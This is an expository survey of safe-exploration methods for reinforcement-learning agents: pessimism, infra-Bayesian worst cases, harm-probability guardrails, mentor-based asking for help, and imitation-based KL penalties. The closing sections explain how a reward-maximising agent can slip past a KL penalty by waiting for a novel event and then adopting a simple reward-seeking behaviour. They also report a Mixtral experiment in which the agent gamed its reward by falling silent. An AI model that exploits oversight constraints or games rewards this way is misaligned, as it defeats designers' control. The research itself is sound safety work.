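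An agent with a mentor can ask for help instead of freezing, but it may have to ask very often. Suppose its set contains one copy in which the next press of the button leads to hell and another in which pulling the lever does. Every policy then has a lowest value of zero, so the mentor must act. If the mentor presses the button and receives the usual reward, that rules out the first copy, but there are other copies in which a later press leads to hell.

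Cohen and Hutter prove that such forced requests eventually stop if the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. For the golden handcuffs design, the expected number of steps on which the agent must defer for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

With L at 1 million, γ at 0.99 and w at 0.5, the limit is about 69 million steps. The true number may be much lower, but the limit doubles with each extra bit of protection.

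Researchers had run into the problem of excessive caution long before. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning method that maximises the worst possible return. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett tried a milder version, which assumes that at each future step the agent has some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best.

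Moderate pessimism later became common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot test its estimates. Many algorithms in this field lower the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the record, since nothing would otherwise correct an overestimate. The agent can then improve on the recorded behaviour by combining its best parts, but it is unlikely to find a good action that the record never shows.

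The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes the agent's pessimism adjustable. The agent has a safe policy to fall back on, and the set of policies it may follow grows as its pessimism decreases. While its model is still uncertain, it may wrongly reject safe actions.

### Worst cases within a hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter's agent compares complete hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses. An incomplete hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which the button gives at least 0.6 on average, whatever the lamp does. The true world has to stay within the set, but the agent doesn't need an exact description of that world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar set when it interprets missing probability as ignorance.

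The agent assigns no probabilities within such a set and assumes the least favourable member. This is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities wherever it has grounds for them. When it updates, it keeps track of the value each distribution gave to outcomes that did not occur. Otherwise, a new observation could change which distribution counted as worst and lead the agent to abandon a plan it had judged best.

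Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple version. Their agent chooses between two options, one of which pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying option also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with one:

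| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning thus protected the agent against a badly mistaken prior, but it did no better than planning with an accurate one. It also lost a lot of reward where danger was rare. In a safe world, the better option yields 0.4 more reward on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times.

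*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how an agent can learn which of these incomplete hypotheses hold. It compares the agent's total reward over many rounds with what the best action guarantees under a true hypothesis. If a true hypothesis guarantees that some action will average at least 0.7, the agent should average about 0.7 or more, but it need not reach 0.8 even if that was possible.

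Over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, regret can provably be kept to about H·√(S³·A·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore tends to zero as T grows, although the algorithm that achieves this is not computationally efficient.

This kind of worst-case planning does not stop the agent from experimenting, because the agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but still explores to learn which hypotheses are true. Suppose one hypothesis guarantees 0.6 from the button and another guarantees 0.9 from the lever. The agent must achieve low regret under either hypothesis, so it has to find out whether the lever really yields at least 0.9. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the lever because it takes the worst case across hypotheses.

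Appel and Kosoy's agent can explore without risking a permanent trap because, under any one hypothesis, each action's set of possible outcomes stays the same in every round. No hypothesis can therefore describe a button that guarantees 0.6 until someone pulls the lever and guarantees nothing afterwards.

### Limiting the probability of harm

A designer can also use worst-case reasoning to check the actions of an agent that otherwise maximises reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that rejects an action if a cautious estimate of the probability that it causes harm exceeds a threshold.

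The guardrail ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. In the earlier example, the weights are 90 per cent for the true model, 6 per cent for the hell copy and 4 per cent for the heaven copy. With α at 0.05, the hell copy needs a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048, so it stays and the guardrail rejects the lever. With α at 0.1, it needs at least 0.096, so it drops out and the guardrail allows the lever.

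If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The guardrail's estimate is then never lower than the true probability of harm. If the true hypothesis has weight 0.5 and δ is 1 per cent, any α below 0.005 is enough. This limit is far looser than the pessimistic agent's 5 in a billion, because the guarantee doesn't depend on having a hell copy in the set.

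The advantage disappears if the lever leads to hell and the true hypothesis needs 20 extra bits to describe it. That hypothesis then has a prior weight of about half a millionth, so α must again be below about 5 in a billion. The guardrail also needs hypotheses that predict harm, so its designers must provide information about what counts as harm. The pessimistic agent does not need this information.

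Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent with ten actions and 1,024 hypotheses about their rewards. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. The guardrail rejected almost all actions when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few and the agent often died. The hypotheses started with equal weights, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require an α below about 1 in 20,000.

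A loose threshold is unsafe even with perfect estimates. A guardrail that used the true probabilities but allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step still led to many deaths, since taking 25 such risks gives a 93 per cent chance of dying. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. It suggests that a mentor could show that those actions are safe.

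In later proposals, the guardrail is an AI system that only makes predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls such a system a Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. It could also refuse to answer questions about situations to which it assigns almost no probability, because its estimates are unreliable there.

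Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds it. An answer can therefore pass if giving it is no more dangerous than withholding it. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm, but they measure harm by the posterior, not by the true world, so their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the posterior gave hell a weight of one in a million, a guardrail with a higher threshold would let the agent pull a lever that really led there.

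## Can a mentor take over the dangerous exploring?

A pessimistic agent can leave the lever alone forever without learning whether it had good reason to. A person who already knows the room could act in its place. But a mentor who has to choose every action might as well do the whole job, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Three designs with proven guarantees use different rules:

| Design | When the agent asks | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
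|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Some remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent wants | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses; a mentor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Regret against the best policy, and the share of steps spent asking, tend to 0 as the agent becomes more patient |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | It expects to learn something by watching the mentor | A computable world; a mentor whose policy is among the agent's hypotheses; a bounded horizon | From its current position, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking tends to 0 |
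| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar state | A reliable measure of similarity; mentor policies that are simple enough to learn | Average regret against the mentor, counted from the start, and the rate of asking tend to 0 |

### Learning from what the mentor avoids

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act itself or hand the step to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. When it delegates, it sees what the mentor did and what followed. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value (a trap), and in every state must take one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some fixed ε. A mentor can meet these conditions and still be quite bad. Where there are no traps, a mentor who chooses at random meets them for a small enough ε, so an agent that always delegated could do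 poorly.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes the mentor as well as the world, so watching the mentor can give the agent evidence that pressing the button never could. The heaven and hell look-alikes predict the same results from pressing the button, but they differ in their predictions about the mentor, who might pull a good lever but would never pull a ruinous one.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, but before each action it delegates to the mentor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. It also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η.

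Suppose the button gives 0.6, the lever is equally likely to lead to heaven or hell, and η is 0.01. The mentor would pull a good lever on 10 per cent of steps. When the agent draws the heaven hypothesis, it wants to pull the lever, but the hell hypothesis implies that the mentor never would, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor pulls the lever, the agent is in heaven. Each time the mentor presses the button, the odds of heaven fall by 10 per cent. After 44 presses, the probability of heaven is below 1 per cent, so the agent drops that hypothesis and keeps to the button. If the lever is good, the chance that the mentor would pass it over 44 times in a row is just under 1 per cent.

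The agent delegates to the mentor only a few times because each delegation teaches it, on average, at least an amount proportional to η·ε about which hypothesis is true. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent has only ln N to learn, so it delegates at most about ln N/(η·ε) times.

Kosoy chooses η so that regret, measured as lost value, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore divides the bound on regret by 10 and multiplies the number of delegations by 10. The designer must fix the discount factor in advance because the agent's settings depend on it.

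The method does not extend to a broad prior. The bound on regret grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so doubling N nearly triples the bound, and with infinitely many hypotheses there is no guarantee. When the agent drops unlikely hypotheses, it also drops the true one with a probability of up to η·(N − 1). A class of all computable worlds and mentors would also include a world in which the lever leads to hell and the mentor pulls it anyway, which Kosoy's assumption about the mentor rules out.

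### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee keeps the broad prior. It has one posterior over all computable worlds and another over the policies the mentor might be following. For every whole number m, it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for m steps. Its probability of deferring at the next step is

Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)},

where the sum runs over every m and over k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring that began k steps ago, and η is now a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. Counting periods that began earlier gives the agent a chance to complete a long period of mentoring once it has started one. Periods of one step contribute at most 1/2 to the total, periods of two steps at most 1/6, and all periods together at most 1.

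Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action whenever it does not defer. Inq has a similar formula but carries out its own expeditions, whereas Mentee learns only from the exploring that the mentor chooses to do.

Both of Mentee's priors have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If its probability of deferring kept returning to some positive level, it would gain infinite information. That probability must therefore tend to 0. By then it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately. If it expected that policy to earn more than its own, it would switch, so its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

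This standard only requires Mentee to match the mentor, so it does not force Mentee to pull the lever. If the mentor presses the button for a reward of 0.6, Mentee can do the same forever. An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, has to allow for a heaven that nobody has found.

But this standard, like asymptotic optimality, does not penalise past mistakes, so an agent that has already ruined itself can still meet it. Cohen and colleagues say Mentee explores safely but is not safe overall, because it may generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting.

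The lever example shows how this could happen. Suppose Mentee's prior gives heaven a probability of 0.7 and hell 0.3. Pulling the lever is worth 0.7 and pressing the button 0.6, so Mentee pulls the lever the first time it acts for itself, even if it has watched the mentor refuse the lever a thousand times. Mentee's beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the world, so it learns about the mentor's habits from the refusals but nothing about the lever. Kosoy's agent would treat the same refusals as evidence of danger.

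### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated 10×10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers were equally common but at least five moves from the start, and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. The agents initially assigned equal probability to each cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99.

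The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose with equal probability from some set of directions. Each of the 100 cells has 15 such sets, so there are 15^100 possible policies.

Mentee earned more on average over 20 runs than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser that the mentor would wander away from. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. Its approximate planner was sometimes slow to find the way back to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

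This evidence is limited because the grid was small, the mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, and the published results come from one random seed, although Cohen and colleagues report similar results from several others.

The size of the penalty also made exploitation fairly safe. Under the agents' starting beliefs, an unknown cell had a one-in-four chance of giving 0.75 per step and a one-in-four chance of giving −30, an average of about −7.3. An agent that maximised expected reward therefore had good reason to avoid unknown cells. The experiment did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might also have avoided the traps. Nor did it test a prior that made a trap look attractive, which would put Mentee in danger.

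### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues don't use a prior over worlds. Their agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. It also faces a stricter test than Mentee, because its regret compares its own run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret keeps growing.

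To learn anything about states in which it has not asked, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, the assumption requires

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′),

where L is a constant. What the mentor would do in one state is then almost as safe in a very similar one. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could still hold, but only with a measure of similarity that placed the two spots far apart.

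The assumption also limits how closely a dangerous state can resemble a safe one. Suppose the 3,001st press of the button is fatal and the mentor would stop after 3,000. The assumption then requires the state after 3,000 presses to be at least 1/L away from every state in which the mentor pressed the button. If the agent's measure of similarity reflects this distance, the agent asks the mentor before the fatal press. If the measure treats all presses as alike, the assumption is false and the guarantee fails.

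The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one through three reductions, each showing that solving one problem is enough to solve a harder one. As an example, we can consider a million steps and states described by two numbers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

1. The starting point is an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every step. If the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, this algorithm makes very few mistakes. The first reduction reveals the answer only on random steps, about 100,000 of them. Because the algorithm now learns from one step in ten, it makes about ten times as many mistakes, or 10 instead of 1.
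2. The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent follows the algorithm's proposal only if the mentor has taken the same action in a state less than 0.01 away, and otherwise asks. By local generalisation, each mistake then adds at most about 0.01 to the probability of catastrophe. Ten mistakes add 0.1.
3. The third reduction turns safety into reward. It treats any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a catastrophe. If such departures have a total probability of about 0.1, the agent loses at most about a tenth of the possible reward, or 100,000 over a million steps.

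In general, with n numbers per state and T steps, both regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 2 this is T^(5/6), which gives the 100,000 queries in a million steps. Over a trillion steps, the agent would query the mentor 10 billion times, or on 1 per cent of steps.

The agent becomes independent far more slowly when states are more detailed, because it needs many more questions to cover the situations it might meet. If each state is described by n = 10 numbers, the agent asks about 530,000 times in a million steps, and the rate falls to 1 per cent only after 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve them.

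Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent aims only to match its mentor, but it can handle infinitely many states, which they consider essential because a real agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

### When similarity is not enough

Local generalisation does not protect an agent if the mentor's policy is too irregular to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that unless the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

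The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at both ends. Since both actions are safe at the ends, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

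Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L is 1, so the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent meets a million random situations and asks the mentor 1,000 times. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks, and its guesses there are wrong about half the time. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

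A learnable class rules this out because its policies cannot vary freely from section to section. For such classes, the paper gives an algorithm whose rate of asking the mentor and extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, both tend to zero. The paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward where its actions have lasting effects. The three reductions later showed that it could.

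The agent also needs local generalisation. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, however familiar the situation, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some learnable classes.

### What a mentor may not provide

A mentor may fail to recognise danger. In some systems, the agent acts freely and a person steps in to stop dangerous actions. Cohen and Hutter warn that this person may not see where a series of actions is leading, even if it is too complicated for them to ever think of and carry out themselves. This is a reason to have the mentor choose actions instead of only vetoing the agent's choices. Having the mentor act helps less once the agent acts for itself, since a capable planner may find plans that the mentor would never have considered.

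Kosoy's agent avoids some of this danger by taking only actions that it believes the mentor might take in the same state. Cohen and colleagues point out that this approach requires a finite set of states. If each situation is new, the mentor's earlier choices do not directly show which actions are safe now.

The guarantees are also only as good as the mentor, because an agent that nearly matches a reckless mentor is reckless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a high-stakes task with almost no risk, it may be better not to give the task to an AI system.

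Similarity is also hard to measure. Plaut and colleagues' agent must calculate exactly how far its current state is from the states in which it has asked the mentor for help, though it does not need a full description of which features matter. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The agent must also observe its state completely and know which class the mentor's policy belongs to.

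Liaw and Plaut argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor. Their agent can abstain instead of asking a mentor, though it learns nothing while it abstains. It tries its existing policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a failure would be tolerable. If the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero. But the agent must already have a policy that works in familiar situations, and abstaining must always be safe.

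### Can the agent imitate the mentor instead?

An agent could try to avoid asking the mentor by learning to predict what the mentor would do and staying close to those predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a model that imitates a trusted person. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the agent and the imitator give to the agent's actions. Developers were widely using such penalties to fine-tune language models when the paper appeared.

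Suppose the mentor would never pull the lever, but the imitator, which has seen only a limited number of examples, gives a pull a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always pulls incurs a penalty of about 10 bits. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real mentor. A good imitator gives reasonable probabilities to what the mentor does, but it may not rule out everything the mentor would refuse to do.

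A broad prior guarantees that this gap exists. For every model of the mentor, the class contains a copy that behaves the same until some new event E, then switches to maximising reward. If describing the switch takes 40 bits, the copies hold about a trillionth of the total weight.

An agent that sampled its actions from the imitator would almost never show that behaviour, but one that maximises reward can wait for E and then adopt the behaviour on purpose. It incurs a single penalty of about 40 bits, however long the behaviour continues. The description includes a number that depends on the imitator's past predictions and may take many bits to write, but the rest is short when the event and the goal are simple.

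More demonstrations do not solve the problem, because the copies predict all of them correctly. The demonstrations only leave fewer simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the imitator. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, or fragments of text, the agent could incur a total penalty of at most 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

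With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With the smaller budget, the agent moved only part of the way towards this strategy.

A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks with silence. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the original model's teaching above the trained agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons for the smaller budget and 89 per cent for the larger. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to adopt a simple behaviour and keep repeating it. It did not test whether plans for near-maximal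 reward are also simple, and Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator.

The remedy in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) is an imitator that again asks the mentor questions. It considers several of the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model predicts that the mentor always presses the button, and another predicts that the mentor pulls the lever 5 per cent of the time and otherwise presses the button, the imitator presses with probability 0.95, never pulls, and asks with probability 0.05.

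As long as the true model is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. If an agent's penalty for departing from this imitator is finite, the agent therefore cannot do anything that the mentor would never do. By including less probable models, the designer can make the true model as likely as desired to always stay in the set, but the agent then asks the mentor more often.

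In a toy test, an imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 possible models of the employee it was learning from. A client would leave once the evidence reached 100 to 1 that the choices did not follow the right pattern. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which included a client request. The imitator asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

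The theory guarantees that the probability of asking falls towards zero, but the questions may never stop entirely. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a modern language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on only a handful of models when a mistake could be catastrophic. Staying close to the mentor also limits what the agent can achieve. Even if the lever leads to heaven, the agent will never pull it if the mentor never does.
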